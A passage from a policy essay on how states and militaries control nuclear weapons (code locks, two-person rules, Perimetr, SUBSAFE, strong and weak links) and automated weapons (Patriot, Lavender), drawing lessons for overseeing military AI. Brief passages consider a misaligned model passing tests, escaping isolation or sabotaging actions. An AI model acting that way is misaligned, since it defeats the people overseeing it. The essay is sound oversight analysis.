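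Britain had more to lose from a lock than the United States did. It has no bombers or land-based missiles to fall back on, and one attack on London might kill everyone who could send the code. The Americans can send the order through an airborne command post if their main headquarters is destroyed. Still, American submarine crews have as much trouble receiving messages under water as British crews do, so that difficulty alone does not explain why only the British went without a code.

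### People and codes in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union gave its commanders much less freedom. During the Cuban missile crisis it controlled the nuclear warheads on the island through procedural safeguards, which held. The warheads were stored separately from the missiles, and General Pliev, who commanded the Soviet forces there, could not order their use or even their release from storage. Moscow had drafted an order in September 1962 that would have given him some discretion, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovskii, declined to sign it. On 22 and 25 October Malinovskii sent cables forbidding any use of nuclear weapons without explicit permission from Moscow.

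Russia also has codes that unlock missiles or warheads, though it is unclear when they were introduced. Lewis and Tertrais list it among four states known to have such codes, along with the United States, France and Pakistan. They describe a Russian system, largely inherited from Soviet times, that separates permission from launch. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff (the military high command) together prepare a "permission command". The General Staff, which holds the codes, then sends the launch order. Until at least the early 1990s, the General Staff and the commanders of the nuclear forces each had to send a different code. At the end of the chain, two officers on duty must act simultaneously.

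Whatever became of the American offer of PAL technology in 1971, Moscow ended up with technical locks of its own. The usual contrast, in which Americans trusted locks and Soviets trusted people to watch one another, is therefore too simple. The Soviet locks restrained missile crews more than they restrained the high command. Blair said that in the late Soviet system the political leaders had the right to use the weapons, while the top generals, acting together, had the ability.

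Tight control left the Soviet Union vulnerable to an attack that killed its leaders. It responded by building Perimetr, a last-resort system that lets officers send the launch order by rocket. They can do so only if someone has already switched the system on, nuclear explosions on Russian territory have been confirmed, and all contact with the political and military leadership has been lost. The British letters deal with the same emergency, but the British crew can fire at any time and has instructions about when it should, whereas Perimetr gives officers the ability to order a launch only after the emergency has begun.

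### France, Pakistan, India and China

France seems to have a code, since AFP also mentions one, but neither source describes the lock. France also has a "security chain", separate from the chain that carries out a launch, which checks any decision to use the weapons. It usually includes a unit of the Gendarmerie, a police force with military status, which reports to the defence minister's office. France controlled its short-range weapons less tightly during the Cold War. According to Arceneaux, it gave its First Army the ability to use them, so that even a limited Soviet advance would risk a nuclear reply.

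Pakistan's locks are the best documented of the four. Khalid Kidwai, the general who ran its nuclear organization from 2000 to 2013, said that the weapons need a code of twelve letters and numbers. Another former official said that three people each hold part of the code. Pakistani officials cite such measures as proof of strict central control. But Arceneaux, relying on other analysts and former officials, reports that technical teams at the bases can probably bypass the locks. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who worked in the same organization, writes that the units must be "technically self-sufficient" and able to launch even if no order reaches them. If so, the locks restrict the units in peacetime but not in a war, much as Wiesner suggested when he told Kennedy that the government could give the combination to an officer in the field.

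India at first relied on dividing its weapons among three organizations, so that no officer had a complete one to fire. Until at least the mid-2000s, its atomic energy department kept the fissile cores, its defence research organization kept the detonators and other parts, and the armed forces had only the missiles and aircraft. Arceneaux thinks India probably has a code lock too, because several retired officers and officials told him about technical controls, though they gave no details. Lewis and Tertrais do not count India among the states known to have code locks. India's 2017 military doctrine puts all the warheads under its Strategic Forces Command, so the old division of custody may have ended.

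China also kept warheads apart from missiles, at least until 2019, and may command them separately. John Wilson Lewis and Xue Litai, whom Lewis and Tertrais quote, describe special codes to prevent unauthorized launch and a procedure that stops automatically if any step fails verification. This could mean a lock on the weapon or only a way of checking orders.

The evidence that China wanted American locks is weaker still. In a short item on the military website StrategyPage, Cole (2001) wrote, without naming a source, that after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Chinese officials feared that military factions might seize nuclear weapons. By this account, they quietly asked the United States for help with PALs, and it refused. If it is true, China made the request unprompted, because it feared its own army. The United States would also have had an understandable reason to refuse, since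 a rival could use locks to move its weapons forward more safely, as the American army had.

Less is known about Israel and North Korea, the remaining two states. The journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in 1991 that launching Israel's warheads required three keys, held by representatives of its civilian and military leaders. There is no evidence that North Korea has any technical lock.

### Theories of who holds the ability to fire

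Peter Feaver, who described the always/never dilemma, sorts these arrangements by who is physically able to fire. Under assertive control, only political leaders have that ability. Under delegative control, commanders in the field have it. Legal authority may belong to someone else. In *Pressing the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) point out that it usually sits much higher in the chain of command than the ability to fire. A British submarine crew, for instance, is able to fire, but only the prime minister can authorize it.

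Feaver expected two conditions to encourage leaders to delegate control of nuclear weapons to military commanders. The first is fear of losing the weapons in a surprise attack, which makes leaders want commanders who can strike back at once. The second is trust in the armed forces, since leaders who fear a coup will keep control themselves. Britain fits the second expectation, but India and Pakistan do not. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, found that India kept its weapons away from its army, even though the army stays out of politics. Pakistan, whose army has often governed, was readier to let commanders fire. Feaver's reasoning depends on civilians being free to choose. An army strong enough to take power can make the choice itself, and armies generally prefer to hold the weapons they may have to use.

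Vipin Narang, who uses the same two categories, links control to strategy. A state that plans to use nuclear weapons early in a war must let its commanders fire early, while a state that plans only to retaliate can wait. India fits this pattern. But Britain also plans for late use, and its crews can fire even in peacetime. Pakistan is willing to strike first, yet it keeps control centralized until a crisis.

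Arceneaux's later work, like Narang's 2019 paper, examines when leaders give their forces the ability to fire, rather than whether they do. Delegative states do so in peacetime, while assertive states wait until late in a crisis. Arceneaux places conditional control between the two. Under this arrangement, leaders keep tight control of the weapons in peacetime but hand over the ability to fire early in a crisis. Arceneaux uses three factors to predict which arrangement a state will choose.

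| Stronger enemy nearby | Threat to the regime at home | Autonomy of the military | Expected control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Any | Delegative |
| Yes | Yes | Any | Conditional |
| No | Yes | Any | Assertive |
| No | No | High | Delegative |
| No | No | Low | Assertive |

If an enemy is near enough, and strong enough in ordinary forces, to overrun a state quickly, the state wants that enemy to believe that any invasion will turn nuclear. The threat is more credible if local commanders can fire the weapons. A regime that fears coups or rebellion wants to deny them that ability, because whoever holds the weapons gains power over it. If a state faces neither danger, the result depends on the autonomy of its armed forces, meaning how far they control their own appointments, deployments and doctrine. Armed forces with high autonomy get what they prefer, which is weapons that are ready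 to use.

### Testing the theory on India, Pakistan and Britain

Pakistan fits the theory best. It lost half the country in the war of 1971, and since 1998 India has spent an average of $44.1 billion a year on its military, compared with Pakistan's $7.9 billion. Feroz Hassan Khan told Arceneaux that Indian forces would break through within one or two weeks. At home, the army has taken power four times. The theory therefore predicts conditional control, which matches Pakistan's bypassable locks and how it stores its weapons. It keeps the parts separate in peacetime, but analysts think they are no more than ten kilometres apart.

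In Pakistan, however, central control means control by the army's high command, which dominates the nuclear organization even though the prime minister formally chairs the authority above it. The locks protect the weapons from militants, thieves and junior officers, but do little to protect an elected government from the generals. Pakistan may also have felt some outside pressure. After the scandal over A. Q. Khan, the scientist who passed nuclear technology to Iran and other foreign buyers, it began screening everyone who works with the weapons, and it repeats the checks every two years.

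India also fits the theory's prediction. Arceneaux judges that it faces no enemy able to overrun it, since Pakistan is weaker and mountains block a Chinese advance. The regime is stable and the military has little autonomy. After independence in 1947, civilian leaders abolished the post of commander-in-chief and put a ministry between themselves and the armed forces. Civilian scientists later built the bomb with hardly any military involvement. But if China, which defeated India in 1962, counts as a stronger enemy nearby, the theory would predict that India delegates to its commanders, which it has never done.

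India's reason for keeping its officers out is somewhat uncertain. Admiral Arun Prakash, a former head of the navy, told Arceneaux that politicians feared nuclear weapons would give the military leverage against civilian authority. That sounds like a threat to the regime, which Arceneaux says India does not face. The prediction would be assertive control with or without such a threat, so the Indian case cannot show that low autonomy produced the result.

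The British case has the same weakness. Arceneaux treats Britain as safe from invasion because the English Channel and NATO's armies stood between it and the Soviet Union. He attributes Britain's delegative control to its military's high autonomy, and the evidence of that autonomy is good. A committee made up entirely of senior officers worked out how to manage the first British nuclear weapons, and in 1954 the service chiefs told Bomber Command that it could mobilize before civilians had authorized it. But early in the Cold War many analysts thought the Soviet Union had a tenfold advantage over NATO in conventional forces. If Britain did face a stronger enemy nearby, the theory would still predict delegative control, but for a different reason.

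Arceneaux says the theory correctly predicts nine of ten cases, but the cases were not chosen blind. The 2015 paper used India and Pakistan to argue that outside threats explained little and that relations between soldiers and civilians explained more. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019), a doctoral dissertation on India, Pakistan and South Africa, made a stronger enemy one of the theory's three main factors. It is reasonable to revise a theory as evidence comes in, but India and Pakistan then can't count as fresh tests of the revised version. It seems safer to conclude that outside threats and relations between soldiers and civilians both matter, and that a military's political standing affects how well it can resist a safeguard it dislikes.

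In these cases, governments seem to have sought control over nuclear weapons mostly because they feared the people who might get hold of them. Britain's leaders had little fear of the Royal Navy and accepted its assurances. None of the three factors measures how likely an accident is or how many people it would kill.

### Whether procedures can replace a lock

A state could refuse locks and still control its weapons through procedures. Every nuclear state except North Korea claims to use some form of two-person rule, which requires at least two people to act together to fire a weapon. The rule can mean two keys, an observer from another authority at each step, or separate chains of command for warheads and launchers. Britain relies on such procedures, while the United States also uses a code.

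Unlike a lock, a person can question an order. Lewis and Tertrais cite an American submarine captain who said he would demand confirmation and a justification before launching in peacetime. They doubt this offers much protection, because disciplined troops would usually obey. A two-person rule also fails if both people believe the same false report, or if they conspire. A lock still holds in those cases, but it can block a proper order when communications fail.

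India's separate storage was in some ways stronger than a code, because bypassing a lock does not give a technician access to a core in another building. But separation delays use, and it works only while the weapon can be kept disassembled. India now increasingly uses missiles sealed in canisters with their warheads already attached, and submarines on patrol must carry complete weapons. Indian officials told Arceneaux that they expect technical and administrative controls to replace separation. China faces the same problem as its submarines begin to patrol with nuclear missiles.

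Some of the same substitutes are available for AI systems. A military can keep a planning model disconnected from weapons, much as India kept its warheads away from its missiles, or require two officers to approve each action the model proposes. These measures limit what a system can do without changing its goals. A program could therefore adopt them instead of alignment methods, and that might be good enough for a slow or isolated system.

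Rules requiring several people to approve an action would be harder to maintain for AI than for nuclear weapons. Two officers can carefully examine one launch order, but not hundreds of proposed targets an hour, and a network under attack may need a response before anyone can read the proposed one. Automation also removes the people who give the approvals. The Ministry of Defence could point to a submarine crew of 150, but if copies of one model took over several of the key posts, a single flaw could lead all of them to approve. The Navy's argument that its officers can be trusted does not apply to models either, because officers earn that trust over years of service, whereas a misaligned model can have a good record in tests.

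Unlike a stored warhead, a capable misaligned system might try to escape its isolation. Keeping it isolated also gives up much of its military value. Like India with its sealed missiles, a military that connects a model to its weapons for speed can no longer rely on separation, so control has to be built into the system.

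## Accident prevention in nuclear weapons and submarines

The American services resisted code locks, which mainly served the people above them, but they had stronger reasons of their own to prevent accidents. A bomb that detonates in a fire kills the crew and destroys the base, and a submarine that floods drowns its sailors. If the need for reliable equipment can make armed forces adopt safeguards, it should do so here, but the record is mixed. The Navy began a strict safety program within two months of losing a submarine. Twenty-two years after the Pentagon set limits on the risk of accidental detonation, the Air Force still kept bombers on alert with nuclear weapons that did not meet those limits.

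### How a bomb can survive a crash

A typical nuclear weapon has a plutonium core inside a shell of conventional high explosive. The shell must detonate at many points at once to squeeze the core evenly and start a nuclear explosion. An accidental detonation usually starts at only one point. Designers call a weapon one-point safe if such a detonation produces almost no nuclear yield. It still scatters plutonium, which is dangerous to inhale.

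One-point safety does not help if an accident sends current through the arming circuits and fires all the detonators together. This may have come close to happening in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. The physicist Sidney Drell later judged that only a single switch, which had stayed in its safe position, prevented a full explosion in one of them. Engineers knew of more than thirty other incidents in which a switch of that type moved by accident. According to Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*, the frequency of these incidents was one reason Sandia's safety studies gave priority to weapons for aircraft.

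Bombers also crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968. Both times the conventional explosive went off and spread plutonium. Within three months of Thule, Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, had issued numerical limits. They appear in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990):

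- If the explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million.
- In normal storage and handling, the chance that faulty components detonate a weapon must be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime.
- In a fire, crash or other accident, that chance must be no more than one in a million for each weapon exposed.

Earlier requirements had often set a limit of "one in a million" without specifying per what. Bill Stevens, the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department, pointed out that if this meant per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons carried a risk of about 1 in 100. Under Walske's limit for normal conditions, the same stockpile would carry a risk of 1 in 100,000. Accidents were more worrying because more than a thousand weapons had been in accidents or lesser incidents between 1950 and 1968, and even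 at the new limit, another thousand serious exposures would carry a risk of 1 in 1,000.

Sandia's engineers burned and crushed components to see how they would fail. They found that a charred circuit board could start to conduct electricity and that melted solder could reconnect a broken circuit. Since they could not predict every path that current might take, they enclosed the parts that fire the bomb in a region that stray current could not enter. Power could get in only through two "strong links", which are switches that stay open until they receive a particular signal. One closes when the crew sends a coded input. This input must be one that no accident would produce, but unlike a PAL code, it does not have to be secret. The other closes when the weapon senses the motion of a real flight.

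Tests suggested that each strong link had less than a one in a thousand chance of failing in an accident. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

which meets Walske's limit. But a fierce enough fire could destroy both at once, so the design also has a "weak link". This is a part that the bomb needs in order to detonate, such as a capacitor, and it fails at a lower temperature than the strong links do. The fire therefore disables the bomb before it can defeat the switches.

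### Retrofitting the older weapons

Sandia had developed this system by 1972, and new bombs began to carry it in 1977, but thousands of weapons already in service lacked it. The accident reports alarmed Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973. In 1974 he and his superior, Glenn Fowler, told Sandia's management that many older weapons needed new safety devices or retirement. Some managers objected that this would imply the laboratory had made mistakes. Fowler then put the recommendation in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission. The letter angered officials in Washington, and the government responded by commissioning studies.

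Peurifoy's colleague Stan Spray began showing visitors the burned circuit boards, and by 1990 Sandia's engineers had briefed about 5,000 people. They got the new safety devices adopted mainly in new weapons. Peurifoy could refuse to approve a design for production, and he used that power against designs without the devices. By his account, the Air Force accepted safety devices as long as they required no changes to its aircraft, no extra work for crews and no Air Force money.

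Modifications to older weapons had to compete with new weapons for money. In 1979 the Pentagon agreed to modify some older weapons, provided that the cost did not interfere with buying replacements. Work on the Mark 28, a common hydrogen bomb, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out. In 1985 a presidential task group called it "distressing" that the first modifications had come 11 years after engineers identified how to make them.

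Accidents in this period changed less than one might expect. In September 1980 a B-52 carrying 12 nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later told senators that if the wind had blown the other way, the result could have been worse than Chernobyl. The same week as the fire, a missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas, killing an airman and throwing out its warhead. The Air Force seems to have improved its firefighting and changed its engine-start drills, but its bombers kept carrying the SRAM-A, a short-range attack missile whose warhead Fowler's letter had listed in 1974.

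The missile came off alert only after the engineers' concerns reached people outside the military. In 1989 Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn, who was visiting Sandia, and Glenn took the matter to the energy secretary, James Watkins. Gordon Moe, who had led a 1988 safety review for the Energy Department, recalled Watkins saying that an accident would embarrass the president. Even then, the Pentagon started another study. In May 1990 *The Washington Post* reported the engineers' concerns, and in June the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered the missile removed from bombers on alert.

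### The Drell panel

Congress also asked three physicists, Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the whole stockpile. Their December 1990 report for the House Armed Services Committee largely supported Peurifoy. At the start of 1990, only 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had the modern system of strong and weak links. The panel described the system as relatively simple and inexpensive, and saw no technical reason to delay installing it in the rest.

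The panel blamed the delay partly on how the government reviewed safety. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the two main safety groups for it, and most of their members usually reported to that service. A one-star officer led a higher committee on weapons safety that included two-star members. In the Energy Department, the post responsible for defending safety against military demands had been vacant or filled temporarily for more than three years. The formal policy was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", and the services largely determined those requirements.

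The panel therefore wanted "red teams" to look for flaws in every weapon. These teams would include no one who had developed the weapon, and they would have access to the secretaries of defence and energy. The panel also wanted to reverse the burden of proof in disputes, so that someone would have to show that a weapon was safe. The safety group at Sandia National Laboratories already worked somewhat like this. Spray thought designers listened to his group because it did not report to their managers. Sandia gives its safety assessors separate funding and a separate management chain.

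The panel praised the care with which the services handled their weapons. A British minister told the House of Lords that all three members had testified that the stockpile was safe, according to Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* argues that safety upgrades to weapons save far fewer lives per dollar than other federal safety spending. The group, which campaigns for disarmament, preferred retiring weapons to upgrading them, and by the mid-1990s it thought that retirements had resolved most of the panel's concerns.

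The cost argument is reasonable for accidents that only scatter plutonium. It is harder to apply to an accidental nuclear explosion, which has never happened and could kill many people or be mistaken for an attack. There the argument depends heavily on the estimated probability of an explosion, and the panel warned that nobody could physically confirm a figure like one in a million for every possible accident.

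### The explosive in the Trident warhead

Another safeguard, insensitive high explosive, clearly reduced performance. It is much harder to set off by accident than conventional explosive. According to the panel's figures, conventional explosive can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs at least 1,200. Insensitive explosive would probably have prevented the contamination at Palomares. But it has only about two-thirds of the energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it and is heavier for the same yield.

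In 1983 the Navy chose a conventional explosive for the W88, a warhead for its new Trident II submarine missile, although the Senate Armed Services Committee had recommended insensitive explosive, which was safer, for all future nuclear weapons. The Navy wanted the missile to reach its full range with eight warheads. Insensitive explosive would have required a modest cut in each warhead's yield, a loss of perhaps 10 percent of the range, or seven warheads instead of eight. A shorter range would have left fewer targets within reach or confined the submarines to a smaller area of ocean.

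The missile's layout made the choice riskier. To fit three rocket stages inside a submarine, designers had put the warheads in a ring around the third-stage motor, which used a propellant that could detonate. If a crane dropped the missile during loading, the motor might explode and set off the warheads. A safer propellant would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 percent. The Navy could also have avoided this kind of accident by attaching the warheads after loading the missile, but its standard practice was to load them together.

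The Navy argued that the safer explosive would make little difference because it handled these missiles at isolated places. That may have been right, but in the late 1980s new three-dimensional computer simulations showed that older ones had underestimated the risk of accidental detonation for some warheads. The panel wanted better data before judging whether the W88 met modern standards. The Navy kept the conventional explosive. In terms of the adoption rule, it knew to within one warhead what it would give up for the safeguard, but had little more than expert opinion about the benefit.

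### Thresher and SUBSAFE

The Navy treated flooding very differently. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board, including 17 civilians. In the *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), the officer then in charge of the technical requirements for submarine safety gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture froze and blocked the air lines.

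The Navy had evidence of the weakness beforehand. During Thresher's last shipyard stay, workers tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 14 percent of the joints were substandard. The Navy let the submarine go to sea, although it would have had more than 400 substandard joints if the rest were similar.

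After the loss, the Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive. It created a certification program, SUBSAFE, 54 days later and issued the requirements that December. SUBSAFE covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and what lets it recover from flooding. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) credits this narrow scope with making such strict rules practical. The scope was still the same 50 years after the sinking, when Eccles (2013) described the program's purpose in *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy*.

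Certification covers design, materials, construction and testing. Each step needs evidence that someone else can check, such as a signed weld record or a pressure test result. Work without a record does not count, however good it was. The program does not accept estimates of the probability of failure because usually nobody can verify them. Walske took the opposite approach, although Sandia's engineers also tried to rely on parts whose behaviour they could test.

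Three offices share authority. A program manager is responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule but can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority accepts. An independent safety office checks both. Before a submarine goes to sea for trials, the manager presents the evidence in front of the other two, and any of the three can stop the certification until someone resolves the problem. According to Leveson, the rules still apply when managers complain that following them will make a submarine late.

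Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat by Admiral Sullivan's count (15 by Leveson's), or about one every three years. It has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. That record is impressive, but the comparison overstates the program's effect, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats and had causes that SUBSAFE does not address. Of the three submarines lost between the Second World War and the start of the program, one had a battery fire, another collided with a ship, and only Thresher sank from the kind of failure that SUBSAFE is meant to prevent.

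The one loss since then was USS Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified and sank in May 1968 with 99 men. In 1967 the Navy had deferred the submarine's SUBSAFE inspections and modifications to shorten an overhaul, because Cold War demands made it reluctant to keep submarines in dock. The most likely cause of the sinking was a torpedo exploding on board, which the program would not have prevented. The loss is therefore weak evidence that SUBSAFE works, but the deferral shows that the Navy waived its own safeguard within four years of creating it.

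Success later made staff careless, and reviews in the mid-1980s found that they had begun to treat the requirements as goals. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made fixing this more urgent. The Navy, which until then had audited individual submarines, began auditing shipyards and its own headquarters too. Its annual staff training also includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. In 2016 a rear admiral at the Naval Sea Systems Command was still warning against "ignorance, arrogance and complacency".

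### Why flooding got a faster response

SUBSAFE is the closest case so far to unprompted adoption by an operating service. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the nuclear Navy, ordered his staff to design the program, and the Navy created it three weeks before congressional hearings on Thresher began. Nobody had to overrule the Navy, although Congress was watching and the requirements came out after the first hearings.

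The dead were the Navy's own people. Submarine designers and senior managers also often sail on the first trials, so they may drown if they approve bad work. A burning bomber endangered people beyond the aircrew and the base. The Drell panel estimated that a detonation of one weapon's conventional explosive could contaminate about 100 square kilometres downwind, and that cleanup would cost at least half a billion dollars. Much of this loss would fall on neighbours and taxpayers.

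A missing submarine was also impossible to overlook, whereas people could read each nuclear accident as proof that the safety devices worked. By the late 1960s, fires had engulfed 23 weapons without detonating any. If the fires were comparable, that record is statistically compatible with a detonation risk of up to about 12 percent per fire. Demonstrating a risk below one in a million would take about three million such fires without a detonation. Secrecy made this worse, because for years even the weapons designers did not see many of the accident reports.

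SUBSAFE requires money and time in dock, but it doesn't make a submarine slower or less well armed. It also restored some performance, since a certified submarine could dive to its full depth again. The Trident explosive brought no such gain. Lost performance cannot explain the delay in adopting strong and weak links, though, because they barely reduced what the bomber force could do. The Air Force delayed because it thought its old weapons were safe enough and preferred to spend the money on new ones.

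### Acting before the first disaster

The military services and laboratories did sometimes act before a disaster. Weapons designers were already working on one-point safety in the 1950s, before the crashes at Palomares and Thule. Around 1990, the government quickly modified some nuclear artillery shells after a safety concern emerged, and the Drell panel cited this as an example to follow. In both cases, laboratory specialists could identify a specific fault, and a fix existed that kept the weapon usable.

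The Navy sent Thresher to sea despite the ultrasound results, and the Air Force kept the SRAM-A in service after the near miss at Grand Forks. In both cases, the people who could delay the ship or withdraw the missile were also responsible for having it ready. The Navy later gave two other offices the power to stop work on submarines through SUBSAFE, but only after 129 people had died.

A military could copy much of SUBSAFE for AI, including the independent office and the power to stop a deployment, but the evidence would be harder to supply. Inspectors cannot measure what objective a model has learned the way they can measure a weld. Repeated trials have the same statistical limit as the 23 fires. If a model completes 1,000 tests without sabotaging anything, its true rate of sabotage could still be about 0.3 percent, or 30 incidents a day for a system that takes 10,000 actions a day. That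 estimate also assumes the model behaves the same way in service as in tests. Engineers could safely assume this about a capacitor, but it may not hold for a model.

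## Patriot and Lavender: when errors kill one's own side and when they kill others

Accidents with submarines and nuclear bombs mostly endanger the country that owns them. An automated system that helps choose targets can also kill people its operators will never meet. In 2003 Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, and the US Air Force soon stopped Patriot crews from firing without its permission. By contrast, Israeli intelligence officers say their army used Lavender, a system that marked Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, even though it knew that about one mark in ten was wrong. The army denies this.

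### The clock at Dhahran

The US Army designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and expected each battery to run for only a few hours before moving. In the 1991 Gulf War, the batteries stayed in place for days and faced Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly at about five times the speed of sound. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, explains how these conditions exposed a tiny fault in the software.

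When Patriot's radar detects a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will appear next and searches only that area, the "range gate". The prediction depends on the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form, so the computer cut it off after 24 binary digits. According to the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, this lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every tick. Over 100 hours the loss adds up:

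100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO's figures are based on a missile travelling about 2,000 metres a second, so an error of a third of a second put the range gate almost 700 metres off.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
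| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the radar was looking in the wrong place and Patriot could no longer track a Scud.

The Army learned of the problem from Israel, which had attached data recorders to its own Patriots. American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. On 11 February the Israeli data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Army engineers released corrected software five days later, but they never worked out how long a battery could run before it became useless. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long, because they assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock.

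On 25 February a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for over 100 hours when a Scud approached. The battery did not fire, and the Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. The Seattle Times (1991) found in Army documents that the software had been in Saudi Arabia since 24 February.

This fault threatened the Army's own troops, and the Army took it seriously, repairing the software quickly in the middle of a war. But it had little data on how its crews were using Patriot, and it guessed wrong. Afterwards it ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear only when the system runs for a long time.

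### The shootdowns of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are much more likely. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, says the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode but came to rely on it after Patriot's apparent success against Scuds. Hawley warned of the dangers of such automation in a 1992 paper, without effect.

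On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several failures. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its criteria were very broad, covering missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered Patriot's signal, had probably lost power without alerting the airmen. The Patriot crew lacked the codes for a second identification method, and their unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

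The British investigators thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited. But the crew had learned to fire early and trust the system. The British report says they had about a minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds.

Three days later an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Patriot crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover.

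Commanders had meanwhile tried to add a pause before firing. They left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile hit a Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

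The software did what its designers had specified, so this was not misalignment. Still, the officer had less command over the weapon than he thought, because an order to prepare it caused it to fire. The Pentagon already required human control over such systems, but in Hawley's experience this often meant little more than having somebody at the console.

### What changed after the shootdowns

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets in the war, and two of them were friendly aircraft. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory to explain why. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that the other nine engagements took place among some 41,000 coalition flights. The board thought largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

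Tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but neither the software updates nor the training had properly dealt with the problem. Training exercises had also repeatedly exposed the identification system's poor performance, and the board was puzzled that nobody had ever had the will to fix it.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, imposed the strictest remedy. After the F/A-18 was lost, it barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile could hit before approval came, so this more or less took Patriot out of the war. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

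The Army's own reforms were slower and less complete. It revised the software, added more oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But when it tested the new software in about 2006, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were "all-too-frequent" in the results, according to Hawley. In 2010 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. In 2017 Hawley still considered the training too short. The Patriot program learned rather little from these incidents, though CNAS may be right that incidents like them drove decades of investment in testing across the Pentagon as a whole.

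"One's own side" also includes more than one party. The Army operated Patriot, but the people it killed served in the Royal Air Force and the US Navy. The toughest restriction came from a service whose pilots were at risk from the missiles, while the Army, whose soldiers Patriot protected, was slower to change. The adoption rule would predict this difference if each service counts mainly its own losses.

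### Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its Israeli sister publication Local Call. The investigation relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. Lavender marks people, while a related system, the Gospel, marks buildings. By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said that AI had selected many of them and that the Gospel helped reduce civilian casualties. Sullivan writes that such tools raised the number of targets Israel identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day.

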